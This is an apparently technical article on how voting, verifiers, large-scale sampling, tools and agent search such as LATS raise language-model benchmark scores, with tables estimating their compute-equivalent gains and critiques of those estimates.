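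| Parameters | MATH: PaLM | MATH: Minerva | MATH: Minerva, voting | GSM8K: PaLM | GSM8K: Minerva | GSM8K: Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 28.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 68.5 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 78.5 |

From these scores, Davidson and colleagues' survey estimated gains on MATH of 1,700 for the fine-tuning alone and 1.2 million with voting. On GSM8K, it estimated gains of only 5 and 6, respectively.

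The MATH figures are so large because PaLM improves little on MATH as it grows. A straight line through its three scores rises by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's score by 12.6 points, equivalent to slightly more than three tenfold increases. Fine-tuning and voting together raised it by 23.9 points, equivalent to about six.

Voting alone added almost the same number of points to the smallest Minerva on both tests, 11.3 on MATH and 12.2 on GSM8K. But PaLM gains about 29 points per tenfold increase on GSM8K, so the 12.2 points there are worth only 2.7 times the compute. The 11.3 points on MATH come out at around 700 times. (The survey's 5 and 6 for GSM8K seem to come from different model sizes, so dividing one by the other doesn't isolate the effect of voting.)

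Taken literally, the figure of 1.2 million means that a plain PaLM would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to solve a quarter of MATH, about 19,000 times the compute of the largest PaLM, the last point on the line. Davidson and colleagues took such figures as a sign that a straight line doesn't capture how the scores grow. PaLM's MATH scores of 1.5% to 8.8% are near the bottom of the S-curve, where progress is slow, and a straight line extends that slow pace to higher scores.

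Another result in the Minerva paper supports their doubts. OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 19.1% on MATH. On PaLM's line, that score would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly fifty times the survey's estimate for GPT-4, a later model. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's training data was different, but it suggests that scores start to climb at much less compute than the line predicts.

The table also supports a more modest claim that requires no extrapolation. Even without voting, the smallest Minerva beats the largest PaLM on MATH, although the largest PaLM had 67 times as much training compute. On that test, the gain from fine-tuning is therefore equivalent to a more than 67-fold increase in training compute. Even this figure may be inflated because the largest PaLM was undertrained, and Lifland and colleagues consider Minerva's MATH result unrepresentative of other benchmarks.

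### Elaborate methods on the same budget

Voting is also a useful baseline for more complicated prompting methods, many of which call the model a dozen or more times per question. If such a method beats a single answer, the improvement may come only from the extra compute.

Wang, Jain and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the main comparison they gave each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting tokens read as well as written, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The simple approach was to sample chain-of-thought answers and vote. The alternatives included:

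- **Multi-agent debate.** Six copies of the model answer, read each other's answers and reply, for three rounds.
- **Reflexion.** The model answers, criticises its attempt and tries again, up to ten times.
- **Plan and Solve.** The model writes a plan before solving the problem.
- **Tree of Thoughts.** The model proposes several possible next steps, rates them and continues from the best.

Voting beat debate and Reflexion on four of the benchmarks and roughly matched them on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. Most of the apparent advantage of debate and Reflexion over a single answer therefore came from using more inference compute.

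Debate starts out identical to voting, with six copies answering independently. Once they read each other's answers, their replies become more alike, so later rounds add less new information. These rounds also use more tokens because each copy reads the discussion. Reflexion beat voting when an outside judge told it whether an answer was right, but not when GPT-4 judged its own work, because the model couldn't tell when to stop. On GSM8K, GPT-4 correctly judged 99% of its right answers but only 16% of its wrong ones.

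Two methods beat plain voting. Plan and Solve beat it on HotpotQA, but only when combined with voting over several planned solutions. Tree of Thoughts beat it by a wide margin on the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 with plain voting stopped improving early on this puzzle, so a larger budget would not have closed the gap. With GPT-3.5, however, Tree of Thoughts did much worse than voting.

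Tree of Thoughts was also expensive. It solved 76 of 100 puzzles for $159.87 when GPT-4 both proposed and rated the steps, and 72 for $33.53 when the cheaper GPT-3.5 did the rating.

Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The models were also from 2023, and one that evaluates its own outputs better could make Reflexion or Tree of Thoughts more competitive.

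### Voting on newer models

Voting has less room to help when a model already gets nearly everything right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using a second model to pick the most consistent answer rather than counting votes. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one answer, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one. With 20 answers, the smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, equal to one of the 250 questions it was tested on.

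Voting over fifteen answers cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate from 2% to 0.4%, and three answers gave most of that improvement. Loo concludes that voting on such tests is mostly waste, but that depends on how much errors matter. A compute-equivalent gain would be of little use here, because more training compute barely changes a score so close to the maximum.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, may benefit less from voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing their parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, a pattern that makes voting reinforce an error. On MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter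 model.

Reasoning also left fewer questions on which this could happen. The share of questions that the Qwen3 models got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. Across the eight models in the study, the two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500. Going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, but it removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both groups.

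On harder tests, voting can keep improving scores up to a larger number of samples. *OMIBench* (2026), which uses olympiad problems that each involve several images, reports that scores rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of samples doubles, up to 16, the most it tested.

The extra compute could instead go into one longer attempt. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare this with voting. In its worked example, voting does better at equal budget when the correlation between the samples' failures is 0 or 0.2, and a single longer attempt does better when it is 0.5 or 0.8. An experiment on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, favours separate attempts. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), voting among independent solutions beat asking the model to answer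 again after seeing its previous attempt. Answering again is not quite the same as thinking for longer in a single attempt.

### Stopping early

A program can save compute by taking a few samples and stopping if they agree. Loo cites two such methods. Adaptive-Consistency (2023) used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy, and a 2024 method used about 70% fewer samples.

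The savings are smaller on questions that are hard for the model. Bahuguna tested a rule on GPQA Diamond that takes eight samples, stops if at least six agree and otherwise votes among 64. The rule needed an average of 40 samples for Qwen2.5-7B and 46 for Llama-3-8B, and its accuracy stayed within 0.15 percentage points of always using 64. Always using 32 would have taken fewer samples and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Agreement was also a poor sign that an answer was right. Among the questions on which Llama's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 29% of the time.

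Stopping samples early can also save tokens with reasoning models, because each sample may run to thousands of tokens. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) checks the answers that many reasoning chains would give at intermediate points and records when the majority answer stops changing. Tokens written after that point do not affect the vote, but a program that stops the chains early must do so before it is certain that the majority will not change again.

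## Sampling many answers and checking them

Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, but a checker that recognises right answers can find the right one even if it appears only once among the samples. With a good enough checker, it can be worthwhile to draw thousands of samples or even a million, far more than the number at which majority voting stops improving.

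### Coverage and selection

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) separates two things that extra samples might improve. Coverage is the share of problems on which at least one sample is right. Selection is the choice of one answer to submit, without knowing which samples are right. A system's accuracy depends on both and can never exceed coverage.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, that chance is 63% with 100 attempts and 99.3% with 500.

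This formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a benchmark 20% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, from which the formula predicts 99.5% coverage with 50 samples. The true coverage is 50%, because the model never solves the remaining problems however many samples it draws. Bay and Yearick prove that applying the formula to the average success rate always overestimates coverage when problems differ in difficulty.

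They also derive how coverage grows if success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of unsolved problems then falls in proportion to k^(−α), where α is smaller when there are more problems the model almost never solves. If α is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that Brown and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2024 in maths, code and formal proofs. In the same experiments, voting and selection by a learned scoring model levelled off well below coverage.

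### A trained verifier for school maths

At OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and a way to select answers to it:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 training problems.
2. The model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right.
3. They trained a second copy of the model, the verifier, to predict those labels.
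4. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the system submitted the one with the highest verifier score.

With this method, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outscored a fine-tuned model of 175 billion that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues compare the improvement to a 30-fold increase in model size. All sizes of GPT-3 had the same number of training tokens, so Davidson and colleagues use the ratio of parameters and put the gain above 26. (175 divided by 6 is 29. The 26 fits 6.7 billion, the exact size of the smaller GPT-3.)

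The baseline probably inflates this figure, as it did with PaLM. The largest GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the smaller one on about 45.

Davidson and colleagues put the inference compute at 200 times that of a single answer, since the system writes 100 solutions and the verifier processes each of them. With the smaller model, each submitted answer therefore takes 200 × 6 = 1,200 units of compute, roughly seven times the 175 units for one answer from the larger model it replaces. A verifier that uses less compute could save at most half of this. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier still works well with a large generator, but writing the 100 solutions alone takes 3.4 times as much compute as the larger model's single answer.

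The smaller model's score rose as it wrote more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search turns up more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the top-scoring solutions improved the results. The best number to include was 3 to 5 when the model wrote 100 solutions, and about 30 when it wrote 3,200.

Coverage can also fall while single-answer accuracy improves. As Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model for longer, its single answers kept getting better, but after the first few passes through the data it became less likely to solve a problem at least once in 100 attempts. The model had become overconfident, and its solutions had become less varied. They therefore fine-tuned for only two passes when preparing a model to sample from.

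### A million programs per problem

AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, used far more samples. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on public code and then on past competition problems. For each new problem, a model wrote up to a million programs. The system ran each one on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of the programs. It then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on further inputs and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the hidden tests.

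The table gives the percentage of validation problems solved with ten submissions. In the "random choice" columns, the system picks at random among the programs that passed the example tests.

| Programs per problem | 1 billion parameters, random choice | 1 billion parameters, largest groups | 9 billion parameters, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 16.9 |
| 10,000 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 22.6 |
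| 100,000 | 21.5 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2 | 28.4 | 30.1 |

Grouping adds 4.2 points to the solve rate with a million sampled programs but nothing with 1,000, because selection matters more as the pool grows. If neither grouping nor the example tests are used to select programs, the solve rate hardly rises with more samples.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from extra samples using the smallest AlphaCode model, which has about 300 million parameters. It did better with a million programs per problem than the 9-billion-parameter model did with 1,000. The 6 × N × D rule gives about 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute for the smaller model and 6.5 × 10²² for the larger, so the gain from a thousandfold increase in samples is equivalent to that from more than 100 times the training compute. This figure is in the body of their survey but not in its summary table.

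The smaller model saves training compute but uses much more compute at inference. The larger model has 8.7 billion parameters and the smaller one 284 million, so the larger model uses 31 times as much compute per token. But the smaller model writes 1,000 times as many programs. If the programs are equally long, it uses about 33 times as much inference compute per problem.

The larger model would almost certainly score higher if both models had the same inference compute. It could generate about 33,000 programs per problem, and a straight line between its scores at 10,000 and 100,000 programs gives an estimated score near 25%. The 1-billion-parameter model needed a million programs to reach 24.2% with the same selection method, and the 300-million-parameter model is even smaller. Li and colleagues report that larger models eventually outperform smaller ones at equal sampling compute.

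### How false positives limit the gain

Both systems used imperfect checkers. Cobbe's verifier sometimes gives a wrong solution the top score, and a wrong program can pass a handful of example tests. Even the tests that grade a benchmark can be too weak. For each of several datasets, Li and colleagues took 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had supposedly solved and inspected one passing program per problem by hand. They found that 30% of the programs were wrong on HumanEval, a popular set of short Python tasks, and 60% on APPS, a harder collection. In their own dataset, the rate fell from 62% to 4% after they raised the average number of tests per problem from 12 to 204 and removed poorly tested problems.

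Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones (false positives), and the system submits the first answer the checker accepts. Each attempt yields an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p) × f. The chance that an accepted answer is right is p / (p + (1 − p) × f), regardless of the number of attempts.

The table works this out for f = 5% and two problems, which the model solves 10% and 1% of the time. Each entry is the percentage chance that the system submits a right or a wrong answer.

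| Attempts allowed | 10% problem: right | 10% problem: wrong | 1% problem: right | 1% problem: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 66 | 30 | 12 | 59 |
| No limit | 69 | 31 | 17 | 83 |

On the easier problem, accuracy can never pass 69%, so no amount of sampling can match a stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt. Accuracy is much lower on the harder problem. The checker still rejects 95% of wrong answers, but right answers are so rare that most of the answers it accepts are wrong.

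Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for real models. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval, used its original tests as the checker, and then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of tests. Weaker models had more false positives, programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Several models could not have matched a single answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. One false positive was a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

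Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even ignoring the cost of compute. Easy tasks are solved early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Without that penalty, when a wrong program is no worse than no program, further attempts can only help under this stopping rule. For some model families, false positives built up slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small.

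These experiments used short tasks and 2024 models, and a subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. The ceiling, however, follows from arithmetic and applies to any checker with false positives. It also limits the compute-equivalent gain to the extra training a plain model would need to reach the ceiling.

A benchmark can hide the problem if it grades answers with the same tests the system used to select them. In the example above, the system submits an accepted answer to the easier problem 96% of the time within 20 attempts. Such a benchmark would count all of these answers as correct, although only 66% are right.

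### Exact checkers

A proof checker avoids false positives. In the programming language Lean, for example, a person or a model can write a mathematical proof that a computer checks step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is valid, so selection adds no errors, though the formal statement may still be a poor translation of the original question. Stroebl and colleagues note that rejecting a right answer is less serious than accepting a wrong one, because the system can keep sampling. Rejecting right answers still wastes compute, and *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) recommends measuring separately how often a checker misses right candidates and how often it does harm.

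An exact checker also lets the system stop at the first success. With p = 1% and a limit of 500 attempts, the system makes about 99 attempts on average. A system that ranks its answers has to generate all 500 first.

*Compile to Compress* (2026) uses Lean's error messages to guide a search for proofs. Each sampled proof needs one check, which takes negligible compute compared with writing the proof. The compute per problem is therefore close to the number of attempts times the compute for one attempt, about half of what Cobbe's method would use for the same number of attempts.

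Checking reasoning step by step with a language model can take far more tokens than generating the answers. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests a system that declines to answer when it cannot certify a solution. Its verifier reads and writes about 116,000 tokens per problem, as many as 19 further attempts at about 6,000 tokens each. On 100 problems, the answers it accepted were right 4.8 percentage points more often than answers chosen by voting on a similar budget, but the 95% interval runs from 8.2 points worse to 18.5 points better. This is too uncertain to show that the verifier is a better use of the tokens.

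### When extra samples beat extra training data

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026), a theoretical study first released in December 2025, works out when more samples reduce error faster than more training data. It replaces the language model with linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The model learns a rule from n noisy examples and then draws k numerical predictions for each new question. A judge scores each prediction by how close it is to the judge's own estimate of the answer, and the system favours high-scoring predictions.

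If the judge knows the true rule and the system always picks the top-scoring prediction, the average squared error for large k is

(π / k²) × s² × exp(Δ² / s²)

Here s² is the variance of the model's predictions, and Δ is the gap between their average and the truth. The k² appears because, with twice as many random predictions, the closest one tends to land half as far from the truth, which makes its squared error a quarter as large.

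More training data can lower the error only by changing s and Δ. Once the model has plenty of data, Δ is close to zero and s² is close to the noise in the examples themselves, which more examples cannot remove. Extra data then barely lowers the error, while doubling the samples still cuts it by a factor of four. Halder and Pehlevan represent a harder task as one with more noise, and the advantage of sampling shrinks as the noise grows. Extra data can also be the better choice when the system follows the judge's scores only loosely.

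If the judge is inaccurate enough, the error falls as the number of samples grows, but rises again beyond some point. Halder and Pehlevan found the same behaviour when Llama-3-8B answered GSM8K questions and a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers. With a judge trained to check each step of the mathematics, the error kept falling almost steadily as samples were added, though at a different rate from k².

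The paper describes these experiments as qualitative support, and the theory is far from providing a rule for setting language model budgets. It compares equal percentage increases in samples and data, which can cost very different amounts. It also deals with numerical predictions, which can be nearly right, whereas a maths answer or a program usually passes or fails.

### Budgets in recent systems

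Programming competitions remain a common benchmark for large-scale sampling because their hidden tests are thorough. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) applied large-scale sampling to the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The model was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The contest has six problems, each divided into subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem.

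The model wrote 5,000 programs per subtask, each with up to 120,000 tokens of reasoning and code, so a subtask could take up to 600 million tokens. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on 100 test inputs, which the model had helped create. It then held a tournament in which the model compared programs from two groups at a time, and submitted programs from the groups with the most wins. The total score rose from 332 out of 600 with 50 programs per subtask to 447 with 5,000, which was enough for a gold medal.

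Most of the benefit of the larger pool depended on how the system chose programs from it. All scores below are for 5,000 programs per subtask and the same submission limit.

| How the system chose programs | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 300 |
| Largest groups first | 300 |
| Groups whose outputs most programs agreed with | 314 |
| Tournament | 447 |

Using the tournament to choose among 50 programs per subtask scored higher than choosing randomly among 5,000. Submitting from the largest groups first had worked best for AlphaCode but gave no improvement here. Only a small fraction of programs are right on problems this hard, so the programs in the largest groups may often share a mistake. The tournament still scored below coverage, which is the score with unlimited submissions, and the gap widened as the number of programs grew.

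Better models need fewer samples to get strong results. Samadi and colleagues report that AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs per problem in 2023 to beat 85% of participants on Codeforces, a programming competition website. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a model tuned for the International Olympiad in Informatics, used up to 10,000 per problem to reach a gold-medal score on the 2024 contest. OpenAI's later o3 model achieved a similar result with 1,000 per problem and a simpler way of selecting which to submit. Sample counts alone don't measure compute, because reasoning models generate much more text for each program.

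Attempts are even harder to compare in formal proof. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) describes a system that proves in Lean that programs meet their specifications. A run lasts up to 30 minutes. The system has up to 128 rounds to break the problem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and then up to 128 rounds to prove each lemma. The problems it solved needed about 14 lemmas on average, so a run can involve well over a thousand rounds. The competing systems had 128 attempts each, and two of them had up to 1,024 in a further test. According to the paper, these budgets do not represent equal compute. Lean guarantees that the proofs are valid, but the comparison cannot show how much of the system's lead comes from a better method and how much from more inference.

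## Tools and agent programs

Most of the systems in the previous section run an outside program, such as a test suite, only after the model has finished an answer. A model can also call outside programs, known as tools, while it is working on the answer. Examples include calculators, search engines and databases. An agent program organises the whole attempt by calling the model repeatedly and giving it the tools' results.

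Tools and agent programs produce some of the largest compute-equivalent gains. These gains are also among the hardest to interpret, because on many of the tasks used to measure them, a large plain model does hardly any better than a small one.

### Toolformer

At Meta, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation model and a question-answering system. They wrote only a handful of examples for each tool and produced the rest of the training data automatically:

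1. GPT-J reads ordinary web text and inserts tool calls where they might help.
2. A program runs every call.
3. The program keeps a call only if its result makes the next few tokens of the original text clearly easier to predict.
4. The researchers fine-tune GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls in it.

When the finished model writes a tool call, the program pauses the model, runs the tool and inserts the result. In one example, the model is partway through a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test. It calls the calculator, gets 0.29 and continues with "29%".

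The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on some of the tests. None of the models saw worked examples.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (facts) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Dateset (dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
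| WebQuestions (general questions) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Natural Questions (general questions) | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA (general questions) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

The survey's figure of more than 20 applies to facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and training GPT-3 took about 21 times as much.

The tools clearly help, since switching them on more than doubles Toolformer's arithmetic scores. The figure of 20 is less certain, because Toolformer slightly outscores GPT-3 on ASDiv even with its tools off, so the same method would give fine-tuning alone a gain above 20. The figure is also less certain because the two models come from different families.

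The comparison with GPT-3 is also misleading on the translation test, which asks questions in six languages about a paragraph in English. Toolformer beats GPT-3 in five of the six, which would again suggest a gain above 20, but GPT-3 scored badly mostly because it failed to answer in English when told to. Compared with plain GPT-J, Toolformer does better in three languages and worse in three. Davidson and colleagues therefore recorded no gain for translation.

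Toolformer scores lower than GPT-3 on the general questions, so the survey compares it with OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model with about seven times GPT-J's training compute, and puts the gain above 7. But OPT scores barely higher than plain GPT-J on these tests, and on Natural Questions it scores lower, at 11.4%. By the same comparison, GPT-J with no enhancement would have a gain above 7 on Natural Questions. Linear interpolation between the scores of GPT-J and GPT-3 gives gains of about 9 on WebQuestions, 5 on Natural Questions and 2 on TriviaQA.

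The date test is an extreme case because its questions, such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago, depend on today's date, which a model can't learn from any amount of training. GPT-J gets 3.9% right, OPT 1.3% and GPT-3 0.8%. A fairer baseline would be a plain model with the date in its prompt.

### WebGPT and flat baselines

OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model reads a summary of the question, the current page and its past actions, then issues one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the passages it has quoted. OpenAI trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. It also used about 16,000 human comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will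 prefer.

The survey gives WebGPT a gain of about 13 on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved its answers more than enlarging the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters did. But every model in this comparison had the browser, so the figure measures the value of more demonstrations and is little evidence of the browser's value.

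The improvement behind the figure of 13 is also modest. Nakano and colleagues scored answers on a scale where a one-point lead means people prefer the answer about 73% of the time. Each doubling of model size added roughly 0.09 points, so going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters adds about 0.34 points, and people would prefer the larger model's answer about 58% of the time.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the survey puts the gain above 220. The smallest WebGPT, with 760 million parameters, outscored plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. This result reflects GPT-3's weakness on the test more than WebGPT's strength. Larger versions of GPT-3 do not give a higher share of answers that are both true and informative, because a model trained to predict human writing also learns to repeat the misconceptions in it.

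When the baseline score doesn't change with model size, the estimated gain depends only on which models the researchers tested. The figure of 220 is roughly the ratio between the largest and smallest versions of GPT-3 in the experiment. If OpenAI had also tested a plain model ten times larger and found the same score, the bound would have risen to 2,200 without any change to WebGPT. Lifland and colleagues note that the gain could be infinite on tests where larger models do worse.

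WebGPT improved on GPT-3. Its largest version gave true answers 75% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. But besides using a browser, even the smallest WebGPT wrote four answers per question, and a reward model chose among them. People also judged WebGPT's answers, while GPT-3's were scored automatically.

### What a per-use cost of 1 leaves out

The survey lists the inference cost of both Toolformer and WebGPT as 1, meaning no increase. That is about right for a calculator or a calendar, because the call and its result add only a few tokens and the tool's own computation is negligible.

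The inference cost of 1 is too low for Toolformer's question-answering tool, Atlas, because Atlas is itself a language model and uses compute for each question. Toolformer called Atlas on 98.1% of the questions in the fact tests. The measured gain also leaves out the compute used to train Atlas, so a good part of the gain on facts comes from having a second trained model to ask. One limitation Schick and colleagues list is that the computational cost of a call does not affect whether Toolformer makes one.

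The survey's 0.1% figure for one-time compute is also incomplete, because it covers the fine-tuning but not the search for useful tool calls. For the calculator, processing more than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful examples.

WebGPT increases inference compute much more, because the model reads a new prompt at every browsing step and can take up to 100 actions. Suppose a direct answer uses 300 tokens, including the question, while a browsing attempt uses 20 steps of 1,000 tokens each, plus 1,250 tokens for the final answer and its quoted passages. The attempt uses 21,250 tokens, about 71 times as many as the direct answer. The largest WebGPT makes 64 attempts per question, which raises the factor to about 4,500.

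Under the same assumptions, the 760-million-parameter WebGPT uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for its four attempts at a question, while plain GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters uses about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for one direct answer. The smaller model takes far less compute to train but about as much per question, even before counting the reward model and its searches on Microsoft's Bing.

The survey's cost figure for its other tool, RETRO, has a similar omission. RETRO looks up passages similar to the text it is predicting, and the survey gives its inference cost as less than 1.1 times the original. That figure includes the extra parameters but not the database search, on the grounds that each search serves many tokens.

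### Tree search with LATS

Agent programs deliberately use much more inference compute. The survey's only numerical gain for this category comes from Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which Zhou, Yan and colleagues introduced in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (2023). LATS adapts a search method that computers use to play Go. It keeps a tree of partial or complete attempts and chooses which to develop further.

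On HumanEval, the set of short Python tasks, each point in the tree is a complete program:

1. LATS selects a program to improve on.
2. The model writes five new versions.
3. LATS runs each version on four tests that the model has written itself. The share of tests passed becomes the version's value, and LATS updates the values of the programs it grew from.
4. If a version fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, which LATS adds to later prompts.
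5. LATS repeats this up to eight times and submits the program with the highest value. The benchmark's own tests then decide whether it is right.

To select a program, LATS starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest

V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s))

Here V(s) is the average value found so far in branch s, N(s) is the number of times LATS has visited it, N(p) is the number of visits to the point above it, and w sets how much to favour less-visited branches. Suppose w is 1 and the point above has five visits. A branch with an average value of 0.75 and four visits scores 0.75 + 0.63 = 1.38. A branch with an average value of 0.5 and one visit scores 0.5 + 1.27 = 1.77, so LATS tries the second branch despite its lower average, because it has had fewer visits.

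Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8% of HumanEval, while plain GPT-4 solved 80.1%. Davidson and colleagues took GPT-4's training compute to be ten times GPT-3.5's, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

Both numbers in this comparison are uncertain. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the factor of ten is a guess. Plain GPT-4's score also varies with the test set-up. Lifland and colleagues found four papers that reported 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scores below 87%, so if that figure is used, the comparison no longer supports a gain above 10.

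Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS uses 80 times the inference compute of a single answer, based on eight rounds of five programs with two model calls per program. Lifland and colleagues counted four calls per program and one more per round, for a total of 8 × (4 × 5 + 1) = 168, and the developers of LATS confirmed that this was about right. Both figures count calls rather than tokens. Prompts get longer as failed programs and notes build up, but LATS stops early when it succeeds.

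If OpenAI had split a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between model size and data, GPT-4 would have about 3.2 times as many parameters as GPT-3.5. An answer from GPT-4 would then take about 3.2 times the compute of one from GPT-3.5, and an answer from GPT-3.5 with LATS would take 25 to 53 times as much as one from plain GPT-4.

### The figure of 400 on HotpotQA

The survey also derives a gain of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 32% of the questions with ReAct, a simpler agent program in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions, and 71% with LATS, a difference of 39 points. In a separate paper, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with ordinary prompting. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, a 39-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15),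 or about 400.

The slope comes from only two data points, and the calculation extrapolates it to a difference more than twice as large as the one measured. The gain would have been about 90 if the gap between the two models had been 20 points instead of 15, and about 1,800 if the gap had been 12 points. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain.

The agent also received feedback from the test environment on whether each proposed answer was right, which a real user would not know, and LATS could make up to 50 attempts. The 71% is therefore closer to coverage, the share of questions on which at least one attempt succeeds, than to ordinary accuracy. Zhou and colleagues followed earlier work in using this set-up, applied it to every method they compared, and tested 100 questions.

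Tree search did better than plain repetition under these conditions. ReAct reached 42% with 250 separate attempts. LATS, which uses tree search, reached 48% with 50 attempts when it considered one possible next step at a time, and 63% when it considered five. The five-option version used an average of about 173,000 tokens on each question it solved.

### Tasks a plain model cannot attempt

HumanEval and HotpotQA are unusual among agent benchmarks because a plain model can attempt an answer. Davidson and colleagues also describe an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and one that runs chemistry experiments with laboratory equipment. A plain model of any size scores zero on these tasks, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

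Calling the gain infinite would not distinguish a clumsy agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries from one that always succeeds. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a task that requires actions on the internet. A hypothetical GPT-6 without internet access would probably do worse on it than GPT-4 with access, but we could infer little from this about how much GPT-4 gained in general ability.

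Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent programs on the same benchmark instead. If both use the same model and the same tools, the difference in score measures how much better one program organises the work. It does not measure the value of tool access, because both programs have it.

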